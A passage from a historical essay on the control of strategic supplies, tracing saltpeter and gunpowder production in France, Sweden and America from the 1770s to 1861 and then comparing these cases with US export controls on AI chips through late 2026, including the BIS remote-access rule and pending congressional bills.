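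In *La chimie appliquée aux arts*, Bret (2017) reports that nitre beds supplied nearly 350,000 livres of saltpeter in 1780, or 13.8 percent of the total, up from 1.1 percent in 1775. The beds therefore accounted for around two fifths of the increase in total production over those five years. Most French saltpeter still came from digging and scraping.

Many of the beds lost money. In 1778 the chemist Guyton de Morveau and several partners leased waste ground outside Dijon to build a large one, which opened in February 1780. They hoped eventually to make 45,000 French pounds (about 22 tons) of saltpeter every two years. By 1786 they had invested more than 40,000 livres and got nothing back. That year someone opened the sluices of some ponds uphill, and the flood destroyed two years' production in a day. Guyton and his main partner sold the works in 1788 for 24,000 livres.

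Turgot's reform only partly ended forced digging, though it is often credited with ending it. A royal order of 8 August 1777 exempted communities that set up their own nitre beds, but all others still had to let the saltpetermen in. One village priest in Burgundy built a bed to spare his parishioners these visits. In 1791 the National Assembly was considering whether to abolish the saltpetermen's privileges, but war broke out the next year and the government needed them again.

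### The emergency of 1793 and 1794

By 1793 France was fighting Britain and most of its neighbors, and the Royal Navy was cutting off French imports. On 21 September the Convention nationale, the revolutionary parliament, gave the government first claim to all the ashes, potash, sulfur and charcoal needed for powder, in return for compensation. In December the Convention's *Instruction sur l'exploitation du salpêtre* appealed to every citizen to extract saltpeter from cellars, stables and barns and explained how to do it. Early in 1794 each district sent two gunners to Paris for short courses on saltpeter, powder and cannon, and many then went home to teach others.

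Bertrand Barère, a member of the Committee of Public Safety, which ran the war, described the results in a speech on 14 July 1794, *Rapport du représentant Barère, au nom du comité de salut public* (Barrère de Vieuzac, Brunel and Alquier 1982). He counted more than 6,000 saltpeter workshops, compared with about 800 under Lavoisier. Those in Paris were making about 90,000 livres of saltpeter every ten days. At that rate, the city alone would have produced about 1,600 tons in a year, nearly as much as the whole country produced in 1788. A new refinery in Paris purified 30,000 livres a day, using a process that took days instead of two months. The factory at Grenelle, on the edge of the city, made 25,000 livres of gunpowder a day.

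Barère was giving a patriotic speech on the anniversary of the fall of the Bastille, so he had good reason to choose his most favorable figures. His total of 20 million livres of saltpeter a year was a target. The Committee had ordered every district to deliver at least 1,000 livres every ten days, and he threatened those that were slow. He also admitted that many districts were held up by a shortage of potash, which France had previously imported. The government was trying to make potash at home and to save it by having glassmakers and laundries use soda extracted from sea salt instead.

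Even so, French workshops seem to have made about 16 million livres (7,800 tons) of saltpeter in their best year, over four times the output of 1788. The campaign to produce it had begun only months earlier.

Rapid expansion also made production more dangerous. *The Grenelle Gunpowder Factory Explosion* (Le Roux, 2017) describes how builders put up about fifteen workshops at Grenelle in two months. The chemist Carny had cut the mixing time from 21 hours to four by tumbling the ingredients in barrels. By the end of June, more than 1,500 people were working in a factory meant for about 700, and over the summer it made more than 30 percent of France's powder. Barère praised concentrating production there because it put the work out of reach of traitors and enemy armies near the frontier. A fire destroyed the refinery on the night of 20 August. Eleven days later the factory blew up, killing about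 600 people, and the Convention then spread the work among several isolated sites.

### Whether the supply collapsed

Frey thinks these emergency measures kept production up only for the first three years of the war, after which the French saltpeter industry collapsed. According to Reviews in History, Cressy found that the reformed system met Revolutionary France's needs. Bret also believes the powder service came through the Revolution without any real upheaval, and he credits the reforms made since 1775. Robert Multhauf's well-known study of the French program is less clearly optimistic. Mauskopf describes its subject as Lavoisier's "unsuccessful attempt" to develop artificial saltpeter.

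Output fell to about 5 million livres in the year after the peak, less than a third of the peak level. That was still around 2,400 tons, more than France had made in any prewar year for which there is a figure. Part of the fall was unavoidable, because the workshops of 1794 were using up nitrate that had built up under floors and in walls over several years, and the ground needed time to recover. The government also wanted less from Paris, where it wound down war production after the Committee's leaders fell from power in the summer of 1794.

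Frey blames the trouble partly on Lavoisier's arrest, which he says disrupted the powder works at Essonnes, but Lavoisier had already left the administration in 1792. Frey has better evidence from Napoleon, who begged for ammunition and seized saltpeter in occupied towns during his Italian campaigns, and complained in 1800 that field guns were useless without 1,000 rounds each. But generals often complain about ammunition, and a shortage in Italy could have come from bad roads or a lack of money. Frey also reports that French output of musket powder later reached about 680 tons a year, double the rate of the 1790s. This gave each soldier only thirty rounds, while British soldiers often carried three times as many. These figures suggest that the industry was too small for Napoleon's armies but had not permanently collapsed.

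The collection of 1794 therefore worked as an emergency measure, while the older reforms kept France supplied with smaller amounts. Nitre beds were the least successful part of the effort. After the wars, cheap Indian saltpeter returned, and in 1840 the government stopped paying bounties to French producers. In 1870, when the chemist Marcellin Berthelot looked for saltpeter to help defend Paris against the Prussians, he found only one or two small producers in all of Champagne.

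### Sweden and the German states

Sweden had gone further than France with artificial saltpeter, and the French used Swedish designs for their own beds. By 1783 Sweden was making 255 tons a year, enough for about 340 tons of powder. Frey describes the system as well regulated but enormously expensive. Much of the expense did not appear in government accounts, because dung used in nitre beds could not fertilize fields. Landlords and peasants across western Europe saw the collectors as little better than thieves licensed to take their fertilizer.

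German states had been trying to make artificial saltpeter since the Middle Ages, but a late eighteenth-century German scholar, whom Frey cites, found that almost all of them had given up by the 1790s. Most decided that the effort was not worthwhile because Indian saltpeter from England and Holland was three times cheaper, more plentiful and of better quality.

According to French accounts from the Seven Years' War, France paid 600,000 livres for 761 tons of homemade saltpeter. If Indian saltpeter would have cost a third as much, France was paying roughly 400,000 livres extra. This was a small price for staying in a war, but a state that wanted to keep its saltpetermen in practice had to pay a similar premium in peacetime too.

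The German states saved that money and accepted the risk of relying on imports. When the French overran Holland in 1795, they took the Dutch East India Company's saltpeter and closed the Rhine, which German armies had been using to import Dutch and Danish powder. The armies' supply failed because the French had captured the route, even though Britain, which owned the Indian saltpeter, was on their side and willing to sell.

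### Using less powder

A state could also get more shots from the same amount of saltpeter. In the 1740s gun founders began to bore cannon from solid castings instead of casting them hollow around a core. A bored barrel was straighter and more even, so the ball could fit more closely and less gas leaked past it, so a smaller charge could throw the ball just as far. Frey credits the method to the Dutch, dates it to 1747, and claims that it doubled or even quadrupled the effectiveness of European powder stocks overnight.

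The change cannot have happened "overnight", since armies first had to replace or rework their old guns. The method also did nothing for muskets. Frey himself places the combination of these improvements only around the time of the Seven Years' War, about ten years later. Still, even a modest saving on cannon powder would have been very valuable. If the new guns needed a third less powder, an army could fire 50% more shots from the same stock, without digging up stables for more saltpeter.

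Chemists looked for savings by changing the powder's composition. French makers raised the share of saltpeter to 76 percent, and in tests in 1778 their powder apparently outperformed the British. In 1785 Lavoisier's administration tried making powder without sulfur. Three years later it tested potassium chlorate as a replacement for saltpeter, since chlorate also supplies oxygen to the burning charcoal. Chlorate could have ended France's need for saltpeter, but chlorate powder is unstable. In October 1788 it exploded at Essonnes, killing three people and narrowly missing Lavoisier.

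Using less powder per shot did not reduce armies' total consumption. Paper cartridges, for example, replaced haphazard measuring with a fixed charge, but they also let soldiers load faster and use up their powder sooner. British powder consumption more than doubled between the Seven Years' War and the American Revolutionary War.

Frey argues that the powder shortage also shaped French tactics. Napoleon gave most of his powder to massed artillery and had much of his infantry attack with the bayonet in deep columns. These tactics worked well against continental armies between 1806 and 1812 but failed against British troops, who had more ammunition and practiced with live rounds. French military writers had proposed such columns before the war, so the shortage probably encouraged the tactics more than it caused them.

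### Nitrate from Chile and from the air

Britain lost its control over the saltpeter supply during the nineteenth century, mostly because of discoveries and inventions made largely for other purposes. In the 1830s and 1840s investors, many of them British, opened up huge nitrate deposits in the desert of southern Peru, which Chile later conquered. In 1859 Peru exported nitrate worth almost $1.5 million. Just over half went to Britain, and much of the rest went to France and Germany, which had once been major customers for Indian saltpeter.

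The desert deposits contained sodium nitrate, which absorbs moisture from the air and so makes poor gunpowder. Manufacturers could turn it into saltpeter with potassium chloride:

NaNO₃ + KCl → KNO₃ + NaCl

They separated the two products by boiling and cooling, as the old saltpeter boilers had. A ton of sodium nitrate could yield up to about 1.2 tons of saltpeter. But the process needed a cheap source of potassium, which became available only when Germany began mining its potash deposits in the second half of the century. The new nitrate therefore took several decades to replace the old saltpeter in gunpowder.

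Mines and quarries could use sodium nitrate directly. The DuPont company in the United States, whose founder had trained at Lavoisier's powder school, used it to make a blasting powder called soda powder, partly because the company feared that Bihar's saltpeter would run out. Soda powder reduced industrial demand for saltpeter, but the United States depended on Indian supplies until long after its Civil War. According to a survey of 1904–05, northern India still exported more than 19,000 tons a year, over four times as much as European ships had carried in the 1770s. Most of it now went to farms, factories and firework makers. Britain could no longer keep a rival from fighting by withholding saltpeter, because the rival could buy nitrate from Chile.

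By then armies were also giving up gunpowder. In 1884 the French engineer Paul Vieille made a successful smokeless rifle powder from nitrocellulose, which is cotton or another plant fiber treated with nitric acid. Other countries soon followed. Smokeless powder did not need potassium nitrate, but manufacturers made the nitric acid largely from Chilean nitrate, so they now depended on Chile instead of the Ganges region.

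This left Germany in a weak position when the First World War began in August 1914, because the British blockade cut it off from Chile. But German chemists had been working on an alternative. In 1909 Fritz Haber showed that nitrogen from the air would combine with hydrogen under high pressure, with the help of a catalyst:

N₂ + 3 H₂ → 2 NH₃

Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the chemical company BASF turned this into an industrial process and opened a plant at Oppau in 1913. The plant made ammonia, which soil bacteria also make in a nitre bed on the way to nitrate. Engineers had to react the ammonia with oxygen to get nitric acid. BASF was doing this on a large scale by the spring of 1915 and opened a second, bigger ammonia works at Leuna in 1917.

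Germany had gone from a laboratory demonstration to a factory in four years and to large-scale nitrate production in about six. The last step took less than a year of war, but only because the ammonia plant was already running when the blockade began. Any country with the steel, energy and engineers to run a high-pressure plant could now get its nitrogen from the air, though few countries had these at first.

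## North America: guns without powder in 1775 and the embargo of 1861

The American colonists who went to war with Britain in 1775 were much less prepared to lose imports than Germany was in 1914. They had plenty of guns, because militia laws required most able-bodied white men to own one, but they made hardly any gunpowder.

### How the colonies came to rely on British powder

The colonists had tried to make their own gunpowder. *The Gunpowder Shortage* (Dick, 2013) traces the first mention of a colonial powder mill to a Massachusetts order of 1639. Today in Science History quotes another early order, requiring every plantation in the colony to build a saltpeter house 20 or 30 feet long within half a year. South Carolina offered a bounty for saltpeter in 1707, and Virginia did so in 1745. A few small mills kept working until the Seven Years' War.

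British merchants then undersold the colonial mills. Parliament also restricted colonial trade and discouraged colonial industry, but Dick thinks the colonists let their mills decay mainly because imported powder was cheaper and easier to get. Bengal's saltpeter, which Britain controlled after 1757, probably helped keep that powder cheap. Britain could therefore cut off the colonists' supply largely because their mills could not match the price of British powder.

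Dick counts only one working powder mill in 1775, at Frankford near Philadelphia, though others count three. According to Goodrich, the Frankford mill made about 250 pounds of powder a month. At ten grams a shot, that was enough for some 11,000 musket shots.

### The ban of 1774 and the fight over magazines

In October 1774 George III and his Privy Council stopped the export of arms and powder. According to *Naval Documents of The American Revolution* (U.S. Government Printing Office, 1964), they had no idea that this might set off a revolt. The order of 19 October, which the volume reprints in full, did not mention the colonies. For six months, nobody could ship gunpowder, arms or ammunition out of the kingdom, or along its coast, without permission from the king or the Privy Council. Only the master-general of the Ordnance, who supplied the king's forces, was exempt, so a slave trader sending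 powder to Africa needed permission too.

The order left out saltpeter, although the 1756 act it was based on also allowed the king to ban saltpeter exports, and an order of 1762 had done so. The omission probably seemed harmless when the colonies had so few mills.

Lord Dartmouth, the minister responsible for the colonies, told their governors to seize any arms or powder that arrived without a license. In December General Thomas Gage, the governor of Massachusetts, replied that he had made arrangements with the navy and the customs service. The Dutch government helped by forbidding arms exports in British ships, or in Dutch ships without official permission. In April 1775 a second order, *At the Court at St. James's, the 5th Day of April, 1775*, extended the British ban for another six months from 19 April, the day the fighting began.

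The ban did not cover powder already in America, so both sides tried to empty the colonial magazines. Gage had started on 1 September 1774, when his soldiers removed about 250 half-barrels from a powder house outside Boston. In December, after hearing about the export ban, several hundred New Hampshire men overran a fort's tiny garrison at Portsmouth and carried off about 100 barrels. On 19 April 1775 Gage sent troops to destroy military stores at Concord, and militiamen fought them there and at Lexington. Two days later the governor of Virginia had sailors take 15 half-barrels from the magazine at Williamsburg. These seizures gave colonists who had not yet decided to fight a reason to gather under arms.

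Licensed exports were another weak point. *Enough Gunpowder to Start a Revolution* describes the merchant ship *Phillipa*, which left London in May 1775 with 13,000 pounds of powder for the Indian trade and for British troops and loyalists in Georgia and eastern Florida. Rebels intercepted the cargo, which was more powder than Washington's whole army had in store that August.

### Thirty-six barrels

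When George Washington took command of the army besieging Boston in July 1775, he asked how much powder it had and was told about 300 barrels. *Misinformation, Disinformation, and Gen. Washington's Gunpowder Supply* (Bell, 2014) gives the figure as 303½, and *Ammunition Crisis at the Siege of Boston in 1775* (Harrington) gives 308. On 1 August the Massachusetts Committee of Supplies told Washington that only 36 barrels were left in its store. Its earlier return had listed all the powder the province had collected, including what soldiers had since fired in training and at the battle of Bunker Hill on 17 June.

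The 36 barrels were only the Massachusetts reserve. The army's whole stock was about 90 barrels, each holding 100 to 110 pounds. General John Sullivan wrote that this came to less than half a pound per man, not counting what they carried in their powder horns and cartridge boxes. He added that Washington "did not utter a word for half an hour."

At ten grams of powder a shot, including the priming, half a pound makes about 22 rounds. If Washington had divided all 90 barrels among his nearly 14,000 fit men, each would have had about 30 rounds. The 36 barrels alone would have given each man about 12. Washington reported "not more than 9 cartridges a Man," perhaps because he was keeping some powder for the cannon, which used it by the pound. British soldiers carried 60 rounds each.

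Washington wrote to nearby colonies that the powder shortage made his heavy artillery largely useless. He also forbade his men to take long shots at the British, giving them reasons other than the shortage. On 9 August the Massachusetts legislature began to discuss a bill against wasting powder on game birds, other animals and target practice. Hunting used little powder, but the reserve was so low that even this amount began to matter.

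### What Britain could have gained by attacking

Sullivan thought the army would be ruined if the British learned of the shortage before more powder came. They already had a paid agent in the American camp, Dr. Benjamin Church, who ran the army's hospitals. But in a coded letter of 23 July, Church claimed that the camp had more than twenty tons of powder, about five times the true amount. The Americans later caught him because of this letter, and it is unclear why he overstated the supply. On 24 September he sent a much more useful report. In Boston 1775's *We had not one half lb* (2023), Bell quotes Church's claim that the army had not had half a pound of powder left on the night of Bunker Hill, presumably meaning half a pound a man, and that a British pursuit would have broken up the camp. This letter reached Gage, but the chance for that pursuit had passed three months earlier.

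Gage had a little over 6,000 regulars in Boston. A successful attack in early August could have broken the siege, scattered the only large American army and captured its artillery. It might also have encouraged the members of Congress who still wanted to negotiate. Even a demonstration in force could have helped him, since the Americans would have had to fire at it or let it come close.

The attack would also have been dangerous. The British had lost over 1,000 men killed and wounded at Bunker Hill, where the defenders were short of powder too, and nine rounds a man were enough for several volleys from behind earthworks. A victory would probably have set the rebellion back by months, but 6,000 men could not have occupied New England, and they would still have faced towns full of armed militiamen with small stocks of powder of their own.

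The opportunity lasted about three weeks. By 20 August powder was arriving daily, and on the 24th Washington had 184 barrels. Harrington credits the newly arrived riflemen from Pennsylvania, Maryland and Virginia with keeping the British inside Boston, because of their reputation for hitting small marks at 200 yards. The losses at Bunker Hill are a simpler explanation. Harrington also repeats a story that Washington fooled the British with a rumor that he had 1,800 barrels. Bell traces this story to a 1968 biography whose author misused an earlier one, and finds no evidence that Washington spread such a rumor. The British missed their chance because they did not know about it and had good reason to be cautious.

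### Stephenson's tally

The standard count of American powder comes from Stephenson (1925), in *The Supply of Gunpowder in 1776*. It covers the first two and a half years of the war, to the end of 1777:

| Source of powder | Pounds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On hand at the start of the war | 80,000 | 3% |
| Made in America from American saltpeter | 115,000 | 5% |
| Made in America from imported saltpeter | 698,245 | 30% |
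| Imported as finished powder | 1,454,210 | 62% |
| Total | 2,347,455 | 100% |

Foreign suppliers thus provided about 92 percent of the powder, either ready-made or as the saltpeter to make it. *Gunpowder Production in Post-Revolutionary Maryland* (Gilbert 1957) cites Stephenson as saying that more than 90 percent of all powder came from outside the country. That is correct only if powder milled in America from foreign saltpeter counts as foreign. American mills made more than a third of the supply, so their main problem was a lack of saltpeter.

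The total comes to roughly 400 metric tons a year, about a quarter of what British forces used annually during the war. Much of the British powder went to the navy and other parts of the world, so the two armies in America were more evenly supplied than this suggests.

Later estimates differ mostly because they count different things. Revolutionary War Journal's *Gunpowder and its Supply in the American Revolution* gives the same opening stock of 80,000 pounds and puts domestic output at 100,000 pounds, close to Stephenson's figure for powder from American saltpeter. It estimates French supplies at more than a million pounds, while Dick writes that Silas Deane, Congress's agent in France, arranged for almost a million. Both amounts are below Stephenson's total of 1.45 million pounds of imported powder, so the rest could have come from other sellers.

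Smithsonian magazine's *How an American Merchant, a French Official and a Pioneering Chemist Smuggled* gives a much higher figure, roughly two million pounds of powder from France by the end of 1777. That is more than the finished powder Stephenson found from all countries together. But his totals for imported powder and powder milled from imported saltpeter add up to 2.15 million pounds, so the magazine's figure may include both and credit all of it to France.

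Some figures for individual cargoes are plainly wrong. Revolutionary War Journal lists fourteen ships that brought 100,000 hundredweight of powder from Martinique in nine days of May 1776. That would be at least ten million pounds, more than four times Stephenson's total for the whole period. The figure in the original record was probably in pounds, which would be about 7,000 pounds a ship.

### Bermuda, the West Indies and France

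The Americans got some of their first overseas powder from Bermuda, another British colony. The island could not feed itself, and Congress had cut off trade with British territories. In July 1775 Henry Tucker, the head of a leading Bermudian family, went to Philadelphia to ask for an exemption. Benjamin Franklin suggested that the islanders might earn one by handing over the powder in their magazine.

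On the night of 14 August, a party of Americans and Bermudians lowered a man through the roof of the magazine, which stood about 200 yards from the governor's house. They rolled more than 100 barrels down to the beach and loaded them onto boats. The governor and the assembly offered a reward of £100 for information, but several of the conspirators sat in the assembly. A ship that Washington had requested to collect the powder arrived weeks later, when it was already gone.

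The raid did little for the army at Boston. Goodrich finds that only 1,800 pounds reached Philadelphia, where officials judged 1,000 pounds damp and a local mill saved half of the damp powder. The rest of the haul went to South Carolina. But Congress gave Bermuda its exemption in November, and the Americans had thus traded food for powder that the king's officials on the island were supposed to be guarding.

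Merchants brought in much more through the West Indies. In September 1775 Congress set up a secret committee to import up to 500 tons of powder, or saltpeter and sulfur in place of some of it. American ships were already hiding arms and ammunition among French produce loaded in Hispaniola (now Haiti and the Dominican Republic). Naval Documents of the American Revolution records that in August the British admiral at Jamaica received orders to station two cruisers to intercept them. Two ships could not stop a trade spread over so many harbors. Merchants on St. Eustatius, a small Dutch island, sold to the Americans until the British captured it in 1781, despite what the Dutch government had promised in 1775.

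The ban did make powder expensive. According to Boston 1775's *John Brown's Gunpowder for Sale* (2018), the Rhode Island merchant John Brown offered Washington's army a ton at six shillings a pound in late 1775, 50 percent more than another supplier had charged in October. Time reports a price of 14 shillings for a West Indian cargo the following year. These prices hurt Congress but also attracted merchants who would not otherwise have risked their ships.

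The French government then helped on a scale that private traders could not match. In 1776 Deane dealt secretly with Pierre-Augustin Caron de Beaumarchais, a playwright close to Louis XVI. Beaumarchais set up a company, Roderigue Hortalez, to hide the official support. France had powder to spare because Lavoisier's administration had recently increased output. By the end of 1777, French aid included 60,000 arms as well as powder, according to Smithsonian magazine. Dick finds that the Americans who defeated a British army at Saratoga that October were firing almost entirely French powder. The victory helped persuade France to enter the war openly.

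American saltpeter could not have replaced these supplies in time. Congress printed instructions for making it and offered half a dollar a pound, but new beds took many months to ripen. By the end of 1776 Pennsylvania had eight private powder mills and a state works at French Creek, which was meant to make 8,000 pounds a week. Explosions damaged the state works in March 1777, and the British occupied Philadelphia that September and took over the Frankford mill. Other mills ran out of saltpeter.

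Some of the saltpeter Americans imported may have come from Bengal, since the East India Company kept selling it to the French and Dutch until their countries joined the war. During that time, the British were denying gunpowder to the rebels while supplying its main ingredient to the countries that armed them.

Powder remained scarce enough to limit American plans. In 1780 General Henry Knox calculated that a siege of New York would need more powder than the army could expect to have that year. The ban and the naval war that followed made the rebellion slower and more expensive but did not disarm it, because Britain's rivals had powder to sell and wanted the colonists to win.

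### Saltpeter and the Trent affair

By 1861 the United States had a large powder industry but still bought most of its saltpeter from British India. The Civil War suddenly made the government a major customer. Wilson (2003), in *Gentlemanly Price-Fixing and Its Limits*, notes that the army and navy accounted for only 6 percent of the Du Pont company's sales in 1860. During the war, the Union army bought about 13,000 tons of powder and the navy about half as much. This powder cost around $10 million in total, less than 1 percent of what the Union spent on military supplies. The Union could easily afford that, but it still depended on others to sell it saltpeter.

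In the fall of 1861 the Union government secretly sent Lammot du Pont, a 30-year-old chemist from the family firm, to England to buy all the saltpeter he could find there or on its way from India. The historian James McPherson writes that du Pont was loading 2,300 tons onto five ships when a diplomatic crisis interrupted him. That much saltpeter would have made more than six million pounds of powder, over a year's supply for the Union army, which bought an average of about 5.3 million pounds a year over most of the war.

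On 8 November an American warship had stopped the *Trent*, a British mail steamer, and seized James Mason and John Slidell, two envoys from the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states. The news reached London near the end of the month. The British government demanded their release and an apology, and sent troops to Canada. It also banned the export of saltpeter and gunpowder, then of arms, so Du Pont's ships could not leave. On 26 December Abraham Lincoln's cabinet agreed to give up the envoys. Britain lifted the embargo in January, and the ships left with the saltpeter.

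Lincoln had other reasons to release the two prisoners that were at least as strong as his need for the 2,300 tons of saltpeter. He did have reason to worry about powder, and news of the embargo had reached America before the cabinet met. But Edward Bates, the attorney general, wrote in his diary that in a war the British navy would sweep the Union from southern waters, ruin its trade and bankrupt its Treasury, and he did not mention saltpeter in that passage. The French government had also sided with Britain. And the captain of the warship had acted without orders, so Lincoln could back down without disowning a decision of his own.

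War with Britain would have cut off Indian saltpeter anyway, so the embargo added little to that threat. The embargo mattered more if Lincoln wanted to stall. Without it, he could have prolonged the negotiations while the saltpeter crossed the Atlantic, and then faced a possible war with another year's supply of powder. With the embargo in place, delay would have hurt the Union, but the cabinet would probably have released the envoys even without it.

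### Why seven weeks did more than seven years

Britain imposed the 1774 ban as a form of internal control, to keep its own subjects from arming. Once the war began, the same measures became external denial against rebels who depended on imports. To succeed, they had to keep working until the colonists submitted, and the war lasted more than eight years. The embargo of 1861 was external denial from the start and lasted less than two months. It also protected Britain's own supply in case of war, so it would have been useful even if it had not influenced Lincoln.

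Britain's demands were also very different. In 1775 it wanted the colonists to give up their resistance to Parliament, while in 1861 it wanted Lincoln to release two men. A temporary shortage might influence Lincoln's decision, but was much less likely to make the colonists give in.

The Union also had fewer alternatives at short notice. The colonists could buy from the French and Dutch, who filled the first cargoes from existing stocks. In 1861 nobody outside British control could quickly sell thousands of tons of saltpeter. South American nitrate had to be converted before it could be used in military powder, and the Royal Navy could have intercepted it in a war with Britain.

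Saltpeter could also be extracted from cave earth and artificial beds, and the Union blockade forced the Confederacy to try these sources. In October 1861 it opened a saltpeter refinery at Nashville that could soon purify 3,000 pounds a day. The Union army's average powder purchases required nearly 11,000 pounds of saltpeter a day. Meeting that demand would have taken almost four refineries like Nashville's and enough raw saltpeter to keep them running.

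The Union could have found other supplies with a year or two to do so. Instead, it used the restored trade to build a reserve, as European governments had done between wars in the eighteenth century. By late 1864 the army had stored enough saltpeter for more than two years of powder, so another seven-week embargo would hardly have affected it.

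## AI chips: controlling computing power by controlling its manufacture

In 1861 Britain could keep saltpeter from the Union because it ruled the Indian districts that produced most of the saltpeter for sale. The United States now restricts sales of artificial intelligence (AI) chips, even though factories in Taiwan make most of them. These chips supply compute, the computing power that developers need to train and run AI systems. The restrictions are a form of external denial, aimed mainly at China.

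### How the chips are made

A company such as Nvidia designs the chip. A factory, called a fab, then builds it in layers on a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the disc to mark where the circuits will go. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows finer patterns. Another step joins the chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. Data center owners then connect thousands of finished chips into a cluster.

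| Stage | Main companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Large data centers outside China | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for the processors used in AI data centers. TSMC had about 90 percent of contract manufacturing for advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. ASML was the only company making EUV machines, which had taken decades and billions of dollars to develop. The market shares date from 2020 to 2023, and Amazon, among others, now designs its own AI chips.

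The United States leads in design and data centers but depends on other countries for fabrication and lithography. It extends its control through the foreign direct product rule, which can require an American export license for a chip made abroad with American technology. TSMC may therefore need permission from Washington to ship a chip from Taiwan to China. Britain had no such power over saltpeter from Sweden or China.

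### Why compute seemed controllable

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI company OpenAI, published the best-known case for controlling AI through computing power. They credit T. Hwang with one of the first discussions of the idea, in 2018, and American controls on AI chips were already more than a year old when their paper appeared.

Training an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. The computing power used to train notable systems grew by a factor of about 350 million in 13 years, doubling roughly every six months. Performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from spending more on chips. A developer who could not get chips would find it hard to keep up.

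They then argue that compute has four properties that make it easier to control than data or algorithms:

- **Detectability.** A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling. It needs a large building and a power supply that officials can find, although an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can disconnect an unwanted user. Nobody can take back a published algorithm, and the American government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict a method of encryption known as RSA.
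- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and measure how fast they work.
- **Supply chain concentration.** A few companies dominate several stages of production, and new ones cannot enter quickly.

The paper also estimates that AI chips for data centers were less than 1 percent of advanced chips made in 2022, and about one in 400,000 chips overall. A government could therefore restrict them without requiring licenses for phones or game consoles.

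Events since 2024 have supported some parts of this argument better than others. Clusters have become easier to spot as they have grown, and one data center planned for the AI company Anthropic in Kentucky would draw 401 megawatts. But in January 2025 President Trump revoked a 2023 order that required companies to report large clusters. Excludability has also proved less useful than it sounds, because a data center owner who can disconnect a Chinese customer has little reason to do so if the customer pays and the law allows the sale.

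### American controls from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, began requiring licenses to sell China the most powerful AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment. The rule covered chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated as fast as before but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the rule to cover these versions, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls in December 2024.

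In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries, and controlled the export of certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It also restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, reversed that decision in July, and agreed in December to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200.

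These reversals came partly from disagreement about the purpose of the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The East India Company's saltpeter sales to the French and Dutch had a similar effect, and its customers used the years of peace to stockpile and expand their own production.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

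Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in other countries. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop this. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains how the rule works.

An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The requirement also applies if the data center takes on these customers later, and a buyer cannot avoid it by building the chips into a foreign-made computer.

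The rule defines significant compute as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 rates about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s, less than 4 percent of a 20,000-chip cluster. The limit covers linked data centers as well as single ones, since an owner could otherwise divide a cluster among several buildings. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites, where it could run existing models but would find it much harder to train a large one.

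The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, though exporters must report the sales. The rule formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions." In early December 2026 the rule had been in force for about two weeks, and some existing rentals could still continue. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals contestable.

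### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress wanted to put stricter controls into law, partly because the administration had loosened some of its own. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the Senate planned to add three bills to the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support on December 3. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Politico, describes the endorsement as significant. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach the bills. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill.

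According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote use and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require the government to track the location or inventory of advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar controls.

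The MATCH Act could do the most to slow Chinese manufacturing, because a fab needs its machines serviced for years after it buys them. But it is also the measure that depends most on foreign cooperation, and ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. Negotiators have already softened the bill. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current one would require American permission.

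The Chip Security Act has a different weakness, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). A version that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits and checks that make a chip confirm its location. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that periodic inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The bill also gives the department up to a year to require these measures.

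Nvidia has acted ahead of the law. Faisal reports that on November 30 it announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track its chips for government audits. Ming founders stamped serial numbers on guns so that inspectors could trace them, but the inspectors had to find a gun before they could read its number. A chip that transmits its location is much easier to find, provided that its owner keeps it connected and cannot fake the signal.

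### Smuggling, Chinese output and rented chips

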